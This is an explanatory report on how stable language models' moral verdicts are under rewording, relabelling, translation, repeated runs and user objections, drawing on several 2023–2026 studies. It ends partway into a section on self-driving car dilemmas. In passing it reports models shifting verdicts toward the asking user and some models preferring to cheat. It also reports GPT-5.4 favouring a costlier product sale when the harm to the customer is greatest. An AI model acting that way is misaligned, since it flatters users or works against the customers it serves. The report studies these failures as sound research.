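# How stable are language models' moral verdicts under rewording, translation and social pressure?

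## What counts as a change in a model's moral verdict?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, about quarrels, promises and family duties. The replies often contain a moral judgment, such as that the user behaved badly or that a friend had no right to be angry. This judgment can change when someone tells the same story in other words. It can also change when the model gets exactly the same text again, so a researcher who wants to measure the effect of rewording must first measure how much the model's answers vary without it.

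### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, meaning all the text it is to continue, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software picks the next token by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

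One setting, the temperature, governs how much chance enters the draw. If *y* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the probability of token *i* is, as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives it,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model must answer a moral question with A or B, and its scores are 1 for A and 2 for B. At temperature 1, the formula gives B a probability of 73%, and two runs of the same question will disagree about 39% of the time. At temperature 0.4, with the same scores, the probability of B rises to 92% and the disagreement falls to 14%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of B approaches 100%, and at 0 the software takes the highest-scoring token.

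Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, which in theory should produce the same answer every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and on a busy server that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

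A one-letter answer leaves little room for that kind of drift. A page of reasoning before the verdict or a long conversation leaves much more, because small differences compound over tokens and turns, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports. Researchers also can no longer choose the temperature for some models. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, shows an error message with the same restriction. With such models, researchers have to ask a question many times to find out how much the answer varies by chance.

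Each of those repeats starts with no memory of the others. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which developers' software sends requests to a model as stateless by default, so the software sends the full history of the conversation with every request. Anthropic's *Glossary* calls the text a model can look back on its "working memory", as distinct from its training data. Two separate conversations therefore share only the trained network. A person who hears the same question twice may remember the first answer and want to stick to it, whereas running a model twice is more like asking two copies of one person who have never spoken to each other.

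Because the model is stateless and the software supplies the conversation history, experimenters can also insert replies that the model never wrote. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) did this in part of *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, a study of moral advice. They fixed the model's opening reply as "Well, what do you think you should do?", had a simulated user state an opinion, and let the model write its own replies after that.

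### One dilemma in five forms

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models original and edited versions of 2,939 posts from early 2025. In one post, a man writes that caffeine regularly sets off his girlfriend's anxiety, that she asked him to make her an Earl Grey, and that she felt judged when he tried to change her mind. The table shows his story in five forms, condensed and with answer options added for illustration.

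| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Original | Caffeine gives my girlfriend terrible anxiety. Today she asked me to make her an Earl Grey. I asked if she was sure and tried to talk her out of it, and now she feels judged. Was I in the wrong? Answer A for yes or B for no. |
| Reworded | My girlfriend gets dreadful anxiety from caffeine. She wanted an Earl Grey today, and I checked that she meant it and tried to steer her off it. It has left her feeling judged. Did I do wrong? Answer A for yes or B for no. |
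| Relabelled | The original story, ending: Answer 1 if I was not in the wrong or 2 if I was. |
| Translated | Von Koffein bekommt meine Freundin schreckliche Angstzustände. Heute bat sie mich, ihr einen Earl Grey zu machen. Ich fragte, ob sie sicher sei, und versuchte, sie davon abzubringen. Jetzt fühlt sie sich verurteilt. War das falsch von mir? Antworte mit A für ja oder B für nein. |
| With an objection | The original, the model's answer of B, and then a message from the user: I don't agree. I think I was in the wrong. |

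The verdict is the model's moral answer about the case, here that the man was or was not in the wrong, rather than the symbol that expresses it. Answers of B to the original and 1 to the relabelled form express the same verdict. If a researcher kept the letters but swapped their meanings, a model that always picked A would appear stable while reversing its verdict with each swap.

The original, reworded, relabelled and translated versions are equivalent forms because they present the same moral decision and differ only in wording, labels, order or language. The version with an objection is a different kind of test because it extends the conversation. In both kinds of test, the flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the question's form or the conversation changes.

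All five versions are also forced choices, which allow only listed answers. This makes flips easy to count, but it can force a verdict that the model would not otherwise have given. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent stories without asking for a judgment, about a fifth of the replies to the unedited ones contained no verdict. Someone also has to sort free-text replies into categories, and people disagree about how. Two human annotators who sorted 100 such replies into five categories of blame agreed on 66% of them, and on 89% when the only question was whether the reply blamed the narrator.

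How finely a study sorts its answers affects how many changes it finds. With five categories, a move from "the other person is at fault" to "no one is at fault" counts as a flip, though the narrator is blameless both times. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, 42% of the flips after edits to the story left the narrator on the same side of the line between blamed and cleared, and 58% crossed it. Instead of using categories, Tennant and colleagues had another model rate each reply on a scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"), which registers a weakening of advice as well as a reversal. Flip rates from different studies can't be compared without checking what each study counted.

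### The noise floor

The noise floor is the share of cases in which a model changes its verdict when asked the identical question again. A model with a noise floor of 8% will change about 16 verdicts when asked the same 200 dilemmas twice, word for word. If rewording the dilemmas changes 20 verdicts, a flip rate of 10%, the excess is four verdicts, which could easily disappear if the test were repeated. If rewording changes 50 verdicts, a rate of 25%, chance accounts for perhaps a third of them and the new wording must account for the rest.

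Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's averages are close to the invented ones. Small surface edits, such as an added sentence about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%. The models disagreed with themselves 8.3% of the time on average, ranging from about 4% for GPT-4.1 to 13% for DeepSeek V3, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits had little effect beyond noise.

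That conclusion is a little too reassuring, because the paper measures noise and flips differently. Its noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict. Its flip rate compares one run of the edited story with the most common of three verdicts on the original. Three runs are more likely to produce a split verdict than one run is to differ from a majority. If a model gives its usual verdict on a case 95% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise, three runs will be split about 14% of the time, but a new run will differ from the majority of three earlier ones less than 6% of the time.

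By this arithmetic, when a model wavers between two verdicts, chance alone should produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the published floor. For the average floor of 8.3%, that is roughly 3 to 5.5%, so the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits looks like a small real effect on top of noise. GPT-4.1 shows the same thing without any correction, with a flip rate of 7.3% for surface edits and a floor of 3.9%. Changing the point of view has a large effect whether it is compared with the published floor or the corrected one.

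Running each form only once can also miss some changes. Rewording might lower a model's probability of answering "not in the wrong" from 95% to 70%, and most single runs would still return that verdict. Running each form many times and comparing the proportions would reveal the drop, but it would take many times as much compute.

### Changes that should move a verdict

Whether "yes" is labelled A or 2 has no bearing on the case, so if relabelling shifts a verdict by more than the noise floor, the model's answer depends on something irrelevant. The same goes for the order in which a user lists the reasons for and against. Tennant and colleagues compare a model that changes its verdict in this way to one that answers that 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. The comparison is fair when the case has a clear answer, but too harsh when the reasons nearly balance, because then a tiny change can alter the answer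 even if the model made no serious mistake in weighing them.

New facts can justify a different verdict. Tennant and colleagues observe that someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee should normally go, but not after learning on the way that their child has had a medical emergency. Suppose the man with the teapot adds that his girlfriend asked him last week to stop commenting on what she drinks. If the model then judges against him, it has responded to evidence. An argument can also justify a change without adding a fact. If the user objects that both the anxiety and the choice are hers, the model may have underrated that reason, and its second verdict may be better. The objection in the table makes no argument, and the only information it adds is that the user holds a certain opinion.

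A model can therefore also fail by keeping its verdict when it should change it. To test for this, Tennant and colleagues added remarks about the weather to some conversations and new considerations relevant to the decision to others. For example, a user who was thinking of exposing unethical practices at a holiday resort turned out to have no way of sending anything out and to be leaving in two hours. The four models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, ignored the weather. On everyday dilemmas they moved by as much as 0.66 on the two-point scale in the direction the relevant consideration favoured. Claude Opus 4.6 moved least. On dilemmas that an AI agent might face, it shifted by only 0.15 on average when the new consideration favoured acting. That could be rigidity, or the considerations added in those cases could have been weak. Tennant and colleagues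 say that the persuasiveness of the considerations needs to be checked separately.

Many changes between the labels and the medical emergency are disputed, and a change of narrator is the hardest to classify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count a change of point of view as leaving the dilemma intact, and when two reviewers audited 100 of the edited stories, both judged that every one kept its core conflict. But a reader may discount what a man says about his motives in his own quarrel because he has a stake in it, and that reason for caution disappears when the story is told in the third person. They concede that such rewrites can subtly change how much agency and intention a story implies, and that this can matter morally.

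Tone raises a similar problem. In one edited version of the tea story, instead of asking whether he was wrong, the man states, "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The researchers meant the line to help him. Three of the four models had found no one at fault in the original story, but after this edit three of the four blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation called him "paternalistic". His conduct over the tea was the same in both versions. The flip could be a failure, or it could be a response to new evidence about the man, who has upset his partner and sees nothing to reconsider.

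Translating a moral question can change its meaning. The German version in the table asks whether the act was *falsch*, a word that also covers ordinary mistakes, because the alternative, *unrecht*, is closer to "unjust". Neither matches "in the wrong" exactly. A question in German may also evoke German speakers' expectations about how far partners may interfere with each other, and whether a verdict ought to follow those expectations is itself a moral question. This report counts translations as equivalent forms, though that equivalence is uncertain.

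These distinctions bear on whether models' moral verdicts report attitudes or only answer prompts, the question that makes their flip rates worth measuring. People usually take a moral verdict to report a standing evaluative attitude, a lasting approval or disapproval that exists before anyone asks and shows in many situations. Someone who calls the man's behaviour patronising presumably disapproved of that sort of conduct before hearing about the tea, and would disapprove of it in other couples. A model's verdict might report something of that kind, with some variation from the random sampling of tokens. Or the story, the labels, the language and the user's last message might together produce the verdict on the spot, with no prior attitude behind it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva lean towards this second view when they write that verdicts are "co-produced by narrative form and task scaffolding".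 Philosophers' theories differ on how steady a verdict must be to count as the report of an attitude.

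## How steady are verdicts on clear cases and on hard ones?

If a model's verdicts reflect stable attitudes, they should be steady on questions that almost everyone answers the same way, though some wavering would be natural where people disagree. Testing this requires many cases already sorted into clear and hard ones. In a clear case, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, human judges overwhelmingly prefer one answer. Reasonable people disagree about hard cases, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) assembled a collection called MoralChoice, with 687 clear cases and 680 hard ones, and put them to 28 language models. Researchers were still testing models on it in 2026.

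### Building the cases

Each case consists of a short context and two actions. The driver, for example, can slow down and wait or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. Scherrer and colleagues organised the cases around ten rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert considered the basis of common morality. Five forbid harm, such as killing or causing pain, and five forbid breaches of trust, such as lying, cheating or neglecting a duty.

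GPT-4 wrote the clear cases. For each rule, it had to invent situations in which anyone with common sense would choose the action that followed the rule. The researchers removed duplicates and muddled examples from its 1,142 scenarios. Three paid annotators then judged whether one action was clearly preferable in each remaining case, and the survey used the 687 cases that a majority found clear.

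The hard cases are less well validated. The researchers wrote 100 by hand, had an older OpenAI model generate 2,000 in the same style, and reviewed these themselves until 680 remained. Annotators marked which rules each action broke, but nobody outside the team judged whether the choice was difficult, and some of the choices are easy. In one, a friend who has written papers for other students offers to write yours for money, and the alternative is to write it yourself. A model's firm refusal of that offer is not evidence of a settled view on a dilemma. When *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reused the hard cases, it kept only those in which annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the relevant rule.

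 The filter in that 2026 study settles which action counts as the violation, but it doesn't show that people divide over the case.

Models are sensitive to how a question is worded, so Scherrer and colleagues asked about every case in six equivalent forms. They used three templates, each with the two actions in either order. One template asked the model to choose A or B, another to repeat its preferred action word for word, and the third to answer yes or no to "Do you prefer this action over that one?" At a temperature of 1, they collected ten answers per form for the hard cases and five for the clear ones, each in a fresh conversation. Two of the templates ask "Which of the following would you do?", which is not quite the same as asking which action is right, so the answers count as verdicts only if a model's choice of action reflects a moral judgment about it.

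### Undecided or inconsistent?

A model can express the same choice in many ways, such as "A", "(A)" or the full text of the action. The action likelihood is the total probability of all replies that choose a given action, which the researchers estimated from the share of sampled replies that did so. The marginal action likelihood averages this figure over the six question forms to estimate the model's stance, meaning its leaning on a case once the effects of the individual forms cancel out.

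Entropy measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. For actions with probabilities *p*, it is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two actions, entropy is 0 bits when the model always picks the same one and 1 bit when it picks each half the time. An 80–20 split comes to about 0.7. Marginal entropy applies the formula to the average over all forms, while form-specific entropy applies it to each form separately and then averages the results. The remaining measure, question-form consistency, is one minus the average divergence of each form from the mean:

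$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_z \,\|\, \bar{p}\right)$$

Here *Z* is the set of forms, *p<sub>z</sub>* gives the probabilities of the actions under form *z*, and *p̄* is their average over all forms. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. An example with two invented models, each asked about one case in two forms, shows why a single number is not enough.

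| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of action 1 in one form | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of action 1 in the other form | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Marginal action likelihood | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Form-specific entropy | 0.47 | 1 |
| Question-form consistency | 0.47 | 1 |

The models look identical when averaged over the forms, but Model X answers confidently each time and reverses its answer when the form changes, while Model Y is consistent but undecided. For X, each form diverges from the average by 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53, so its consistency is 1 − 0.53, or 0.47. Marginal entropy always equals form-specific entropy plus the shortfall in consistency. Here marginal entropy is exactly 1, so X's form-specific entropy is also 0.47.

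Scherrer and colleagues treated a consistency above 0.6 as acceptable, which is lenient. A model that chose action 1 in 85% of answers with the options in one order and 15% in the other would score 0.61. Small samples, however, lower the score. With ten answers per form, a model with even odds in all six forms would score about 0.94 instead of 1, because its answers would split differently from form to form by chance.

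### What the 28 models answered

On the clear cases, most models put most of their probability on the commonsense action, and GPT-4 and Claude Instant 1.1 did so consistently. On the hard cases, most models were uncertain. Part of that uncertainty comes from the scoring, because the researchers entered a probability of 0.5 when a model gave no usable answer to a form of the question, so a refusal gets the same score as indecision.

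Six of the smallest models were uncertain even about the clear cases. Three of them, from OpenAI, answered each form of a question confidently but changed their answers when the order of the options or the question template changed. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that these three did not fully understand the instructions or were sensitive to the wording. The other three, from Google and the BigScience project, gave hesitant answers that varied little with the form of the question.

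Seven models, most of them large commercial ones, leaned clearly one way on most of the hard cases, with an average split of about 80–20. Four of them, GPT-4, Claude 1.3, Claude Instant 1.1 and Google's PaLM 2, agreed closely on these cases. The correlation between any two of the four was at least 0.75, and none correlated above 0.28 with any model in a group of open-source models and two AI21 models. All four declined to assist in the mother's suicide, for example, and would tell a colleague that a friend had won a promotion by taking credit for the colleague's work. Agreement this strong between three companies' models is unlikely to be chance. Scherrer and colleagues hypothesize that training on human preferences gave the models similar leanings. That would make the leanings real but leave open whether each model has a view of its own.

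Some models got clear cases badly wrong. At least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred the worse action when a basketball player could fake a foul, when a card player could deal from the bottom of the deck, and when a marathon runner could take a shortcut unseen. "Strongly" means a probability of at least 75% averaged over the six forms, so these were steady answers. Bloomz-7B1, an open model, made 6 such errors in the 74 cases that involved cheating and 1 in the 307 that involved causing pain. The wording of the question may have contributed. Players do fake fouls, so a model that read "Which would you do?" as a question about likely behaviour would have some reason to choose that option.

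Scherrer and colleagues questioned all 28 models in May and June 2023. The models are now obsolete, so the survey's methods are more useful today than its findings about particular systems. The cases have also been public since then, so newer models may have been trained on them.

### Controversial topics

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) extended the comparison from choices between actions to opinions. The researchers used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia, and to label each topic as controversial or not. Human annotators' ratings broadly supported the labels. The researchers then compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. Their score is related to the divergence in the MoralChoice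 formula. A score of 0 means the answers never shift, and a score of about 0.46 means a yes-or-no answer reverses completely.

Models with at least 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were fairly consistent on all four comparisons, and more so on uncontroversial topics. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions when the topic was uncontroversial, while the gap for GPT-4o was only about 17%. Llama 3's inconsistency ranged from 0 for women's rights to about 0.4 for euthanasia. Some of that inconsistency is legitimate, since a person can think euthanasia is morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it.

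Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, were more consistent than the assistants and about equally consistent on every topic. Moore and colleagues count this as consistency, but it could partly be indecision. A model that gave "yes" and "no" even odds on every question would get a perfect score, as Model Y does.

The study also tested people, and the 84 who answered related questions about a single topic scored 0.29 on average, against 0.19 for Llama 3. This comparison probably makes the model look more consistent relative to people than it is. The calculation uses a definite yes or no for each person's answer, so every chance change of mind counts in full, but it uses a probability for the model's answer, which already averages out chance variation.

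### Newer models on clear and hard cases

The gap between clear and hard cases persists in at least one small recent model. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4 billion effective parameters on MoralChoice. The model labelled only 5 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, but recognised ambiguity in 16% of the hard ones. Reversing the order of the options on hard cases flipped 14.3% of its verdicts. Some of those flips must be due to chance, because the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7.

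The researchers then trained the model on dilemmas from classic novels. It wrote competing arguments about each dilemma, judged which were better, and was rewarded for the winners. The training reduced order effects, with the flip rate on hard cases falling to 6.6%, but it did not improve the model's judgment. Accuracy on a separate test, which asks for the moral of a fable, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

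Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced flips even further, to 2.1%, but the model then called 32 of the clear cases irresolvable. The trained model's steadiness also did not carry over to other tasks. When it judged which of two human-written arguments was better, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure consistency and the quality of moral judgment separately.

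A larger commercial model shows the same divide more sharply. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested AI agents in business scenarios that escalate step by step, and in versions where the context resolves the dilemma. In a scenario about a financial company's transparency, GPT-5.4 often split its decisions almost evenly on the ambiguous versions, and the split moved back and forth between escalation levels by more than the noise floor. When the context resolved the dilemma, it gave the right answer every time. Models from the Mistral, GLM and Llama families were also undecided on the ambiguous versions, but they often failed to recognise when the context had resolved the dilemma.

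Caution about a hard question still doesn't fully explain GPT-5.4's behaviour on the ambiguous versions. In another scenario, an agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive smart-home product, and the extra cost rises with each level. GPT-5.4 became less likely to recommend it up to level 4, then more likely again at level 5, where the sale would do the customer more harm. No reasonable weighing of the customer's interests explains the increase at level 5.

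Verdicts on clear cases are not always steady either, at least for small models. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) put short emotional stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before MoralChoice cases and joined them with the word "Later". The paper tested GPT-4.1 and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. It measured each model's probability of choosing the action that followed the moral rule, averaged over both orders of the options.

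Unpleasant stories made all four models less likely to follow the rule on clear cases. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probability fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. Neutral and pleasant stories also lowered it, and no model did much more than 10 points worse with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones, so most of Llama's drop came from having any extra passage in the prompt. Letting models reason before answering reduced the effect without removing it, and telling them to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help.

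The reasoning of one model, Qwen3-4B, suggests a source for some of these shifts. After a story about a roommate who doesn't value cleanliness, it speculated that the user might be in a bad mood and that this might influence the decision. The question was "Which would you do?", and the model was predicting what someone in that mood would do. Shaw and colleagues also tested questions of the form "Is this action wrong?", which leave less room for treating the task as a prediction. On these questions, the unpleasant stories still made the three small models more likely to answer "It's wrong", but had no significant effect on GPT-4.1.

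### Asking the identical question again

Newer models differ widely in how often they repeat their own verdicts when asked the same question again. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude Haiku model gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. A third model, Luna, gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days.

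Yet Luna's average stance across the items moved by only 0.001, and the Claude models' averages moved by no more than 0.007. The effects of question form that the study was designed to measure were at least ten times as large. A model can therefore be unreliable on any single answer and still have a stable overall leaning. The average can hide changes, since a shift towards approval on one item can cancel a shift towards disapproval on another.

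Ratings of how wrong an act is show a similar pattern. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, rated 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing on a five-point scale. They did this five times within five hours, with the descriptions in a different order each time. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. The intraclass correlation, a second measure, ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4.

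Both statistics come from the same data, but alpha gives the reliability of the average of all five runs, while the intraclass correlation gives the reliability of a single run. Someone who asks a chatbot once gets a single run, so the lower intraclass correlations are the relevant figures. Even these may be too high, because the opening message told the models that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning.

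Reliability also varied with the kind of wrong. It was highest for violations of sanctity, such as degrading or disgusting acts, and lowest for disloyalty and disrespect for authority. Gemini's intraclass correlation on disloyalty was only 0.05, but its ratings may still have changed little between runs, because the statistic compares variation between runs with variation between cases. If a model rates nearly all disloyal acts as mildly wrong, even one-point changes between runs can outweigh the differences between the acts. Oliver and colleagues found that the models did, on average, judge disloyalty the least wrong of the categories.

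*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models three tests designed for people, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much considerations such as harm and loyalty matter to right and wrong. Most models were about as consistent as human respondents across alternate versions of the tests. But when the answer options appeared in reverse order, which doesn't change their meaning, the models had great difficulty keeping their answers the same.

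Asking a model the same question repeatedly also helps to predict which verdicts will change when the text is edited. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that each model's verdicts tended to flip after editing on the same stories that had drawn varied verdicts from it beforehand.

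## Does rewording the story or relabelling the options change the verdict?

Small changes of wording rarely alter a model's verdict on an everyday quarrel. Changing the instructions, the answer labels or the order of the options alters it much more often, especially in hard cases. The fullest evidence on wording comes from the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. The evidence on labels comes mostly from a dispute about self-driving cars, in which one model's apparent moral preferences reversed when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

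### Eleven edits to each post

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write eleven edited versions of each post. They didn't use Gemini as a judge, because models can favour text they wrote. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B read each version and chose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. This produced about 129,000 verdicts on edited posts.

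| Edit | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | A conversation now takes place over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Remove a sentence | The narrator's height, age and weight disappear | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | The weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| Report others' support | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
| Express guilt | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
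| Describe the other party's habits | "This is just how she always acts" | 10.6% |
| Claim innocence | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Report others' criticism | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| Admit a habit | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| Retell in the first person, without forum jargon | "Am I at fault" replaces "AITA" | 21.3% |
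| Retell in the third person | "The main person dated their partner" | 27.3% |

The 7.5% average covers the three surface edits at the top of the table and is slightly higher than chance alone would produce. Some of that excess may be legitimate. The edit that removed the narrator's weight was made to a post about body image, where that detail could matter to the verdict, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict on it.

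The two retellings flipped an average of 24.3% of verdicts, and every model's flip rate was at least twice its noise floor. GPT-4.1 flipped least often (17.2%, against a floor of 3.9%) and Qwen most often (30.2%, against 9.8%). In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under the surface edits but flipped under a retelling.

How often an edit flipped a verdict depended on the original verdict. Verdicts that blamed the other party, which made up 55.6% of the originals, flipped after 8.9% of edits. Verdicts against the narrator alone flipped 29.8% of the time, and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped more than half the time. Together these rates imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, which is inconsistent with the 12.4% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva report. The ranking is more believable than the exact rates, and it fits their finding that models' verdicts are least stable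 on stories that already drew mixed verdicts.

### Did the retellings keep the facts?

The first-person retelling keeps the same narrator, who still tells the story as "I". The edit mainly removes references to Reddit and ends the story with a question such as "Am I at fault?", yet it flipped 21.3% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person raised that figure by only six points, so most of what the study calls a point-of-view effect appears without any change in point of view.

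The likelier cause is the prompt, which changed along with the story. The prompt for the original posts named the forum and offered its abbreviations, such as NTA for "Not the Asshole". The prompt for the retellings introduced an "ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "At_Fault" and "Not_At_Fault". The two sets of labels don't mean quite the same thing. Someone can be at fault for a small lapse without deserving the forum's insult, so a model could reasonably choose NTA for the original and "At_Fault" for the retelling, which would count as a changed verdict. Models have probably also read many old threads from the forum in training, and its abbreviations may lead them towards the verdicts its members usually give.

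Without a control that kept the original story and changed only the prompt, we cannot tell how much of the 24.3% comes from the narrator, the rewriting or the labels. The figure shows that verdicts are sensitive to presentation in general, but it is weak evidence that they depend on who tells the story.

The rewriting also altered some facts. The third-person version of a post about a gaming chair changed "my ex" to "their partner" and dropped "he". Whether the couple has separated can affect who should keep the chair. In the audit of 100 edited stories, one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. Their rate of agreement implies that they flagged only one story in common, so unintended changes are evidently hard to spot.

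Even a perfect third-person retelling would remove the usual reason for discounting a narrator's account of his own motives. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models explained their verdicts in more confident language after the third-person retelling. This would be consistent with the models no longer discounting the account, but the increase was only about one confident word in 1,200.

### When an added sentence is evidence

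Six of the edits add a remark meant to sway the judge, and they flipped 10.8% of verdicts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such flips may be reasonable responses to new information. The clearest example is the admission "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". Someone who has lost their temper over a gift before has had a chance to learn how that feels to the giver, so a second outburst is harder to excuse as a slip, which is a relevant reason for a harsher verdict.

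Friends' opinions are weaker evidence. Friends may know details that the post leaves out, but they have usually heard only the narrator's side and may want to be kind, so their criticism should count for more than their support. The models' verdicts followed this pattern. Of the six remarks, reported criticism from friends caused the largest shift, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, and reported support from friends flipped the fewest verdicts.

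Adding a claim of innocence by the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models distrust narrators who defend themselves. A simpler explanation is that some edits also removed signs of remorse, which is a standard reason for leniency. Gemini had instructions to remove any statement that contradicted the new one, and in one post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" before adding the claim of innocence. This made the narrator sound less sorry as well as more confident.

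When the remark was meant to incriminate the narrator, 1,931 verdicts moved from clearing the narrator to blaming them and 601 moved the other way, an imbalance that random noise would not produce. These results show that models weigh testimony, sometimes sensibly. An admission is new evidence, so a flip it causes is not a sign of instability.

### Changing the instructions and leaving the story alone

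Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separately tested changes to the instructions, which avoids the problem of altered facts. On 1,200 texts, 100 of them unedited posts, they compared their usual prompt with three alternatives. One asked for the explanation before the verdict, another moved the instructions into the system message (a separate field that developers use for standing instructions), and the third sent the story alone, without asking for a judgment.

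On the unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's, a gap too large to be explained by chance in a sample of 100 posts. Sending the story alone changed 55% of verdicts.

The study's most quoted figure is that only 35.7% of verdicts matched across three ways of setting the task, but this appears to include the free-form replies. Across just the three prompts that asked for a listed verdict, each model gave the same verdict in 59% to 68% of cases, which is higher but still far from steady.

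Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the free-form replies. On 59 replies that two people had also sorted, it agreed with one of them 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%. The two people agreed with each other on about two-thirds. GPT-4.1-mini put 40% of the replies in the "no verdict" category, compared with 15% to 19% for the people. Each reply it wrongly put there counts as a flip, so the 55% flip rate is too high by an unknown amount. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies, so GPT-4.1-mini probably sorted typical ones more accurately.

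The sorter agreed well with both people on the coarser question of whether a reply blames the narrator, so one result holds despite the sorting problem. Across all three alternatives, 1,715 verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 moved the other way. Most of this imbalance came from the free-form replies, and it may reflect the models' habit of siding with the person who asks.

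Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the task is set matters more than anything else they varied. Their comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because the two parts of the study used different mixtures of cases. The 1,200 texts contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so verdicts against the other party, the steadiest kind, made up a quarter of them instead of more than half. The researchers also published no noise floor for this mixture. Some of the 22% must be due to chance, but chance can't account for GPT-4.1's 39%, because that model's noise floor is so low.

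Letting models reason at length before answering made their verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3, did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for V3.

### The self-driving car experiments

In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, people around the world decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They tended to favour humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, wrote such scenarios as text for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. In one of them, the car can drive on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill the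 man, woman and boy inside. The two options were labelled Case 1 and Case 2, and the model had to say which was better.

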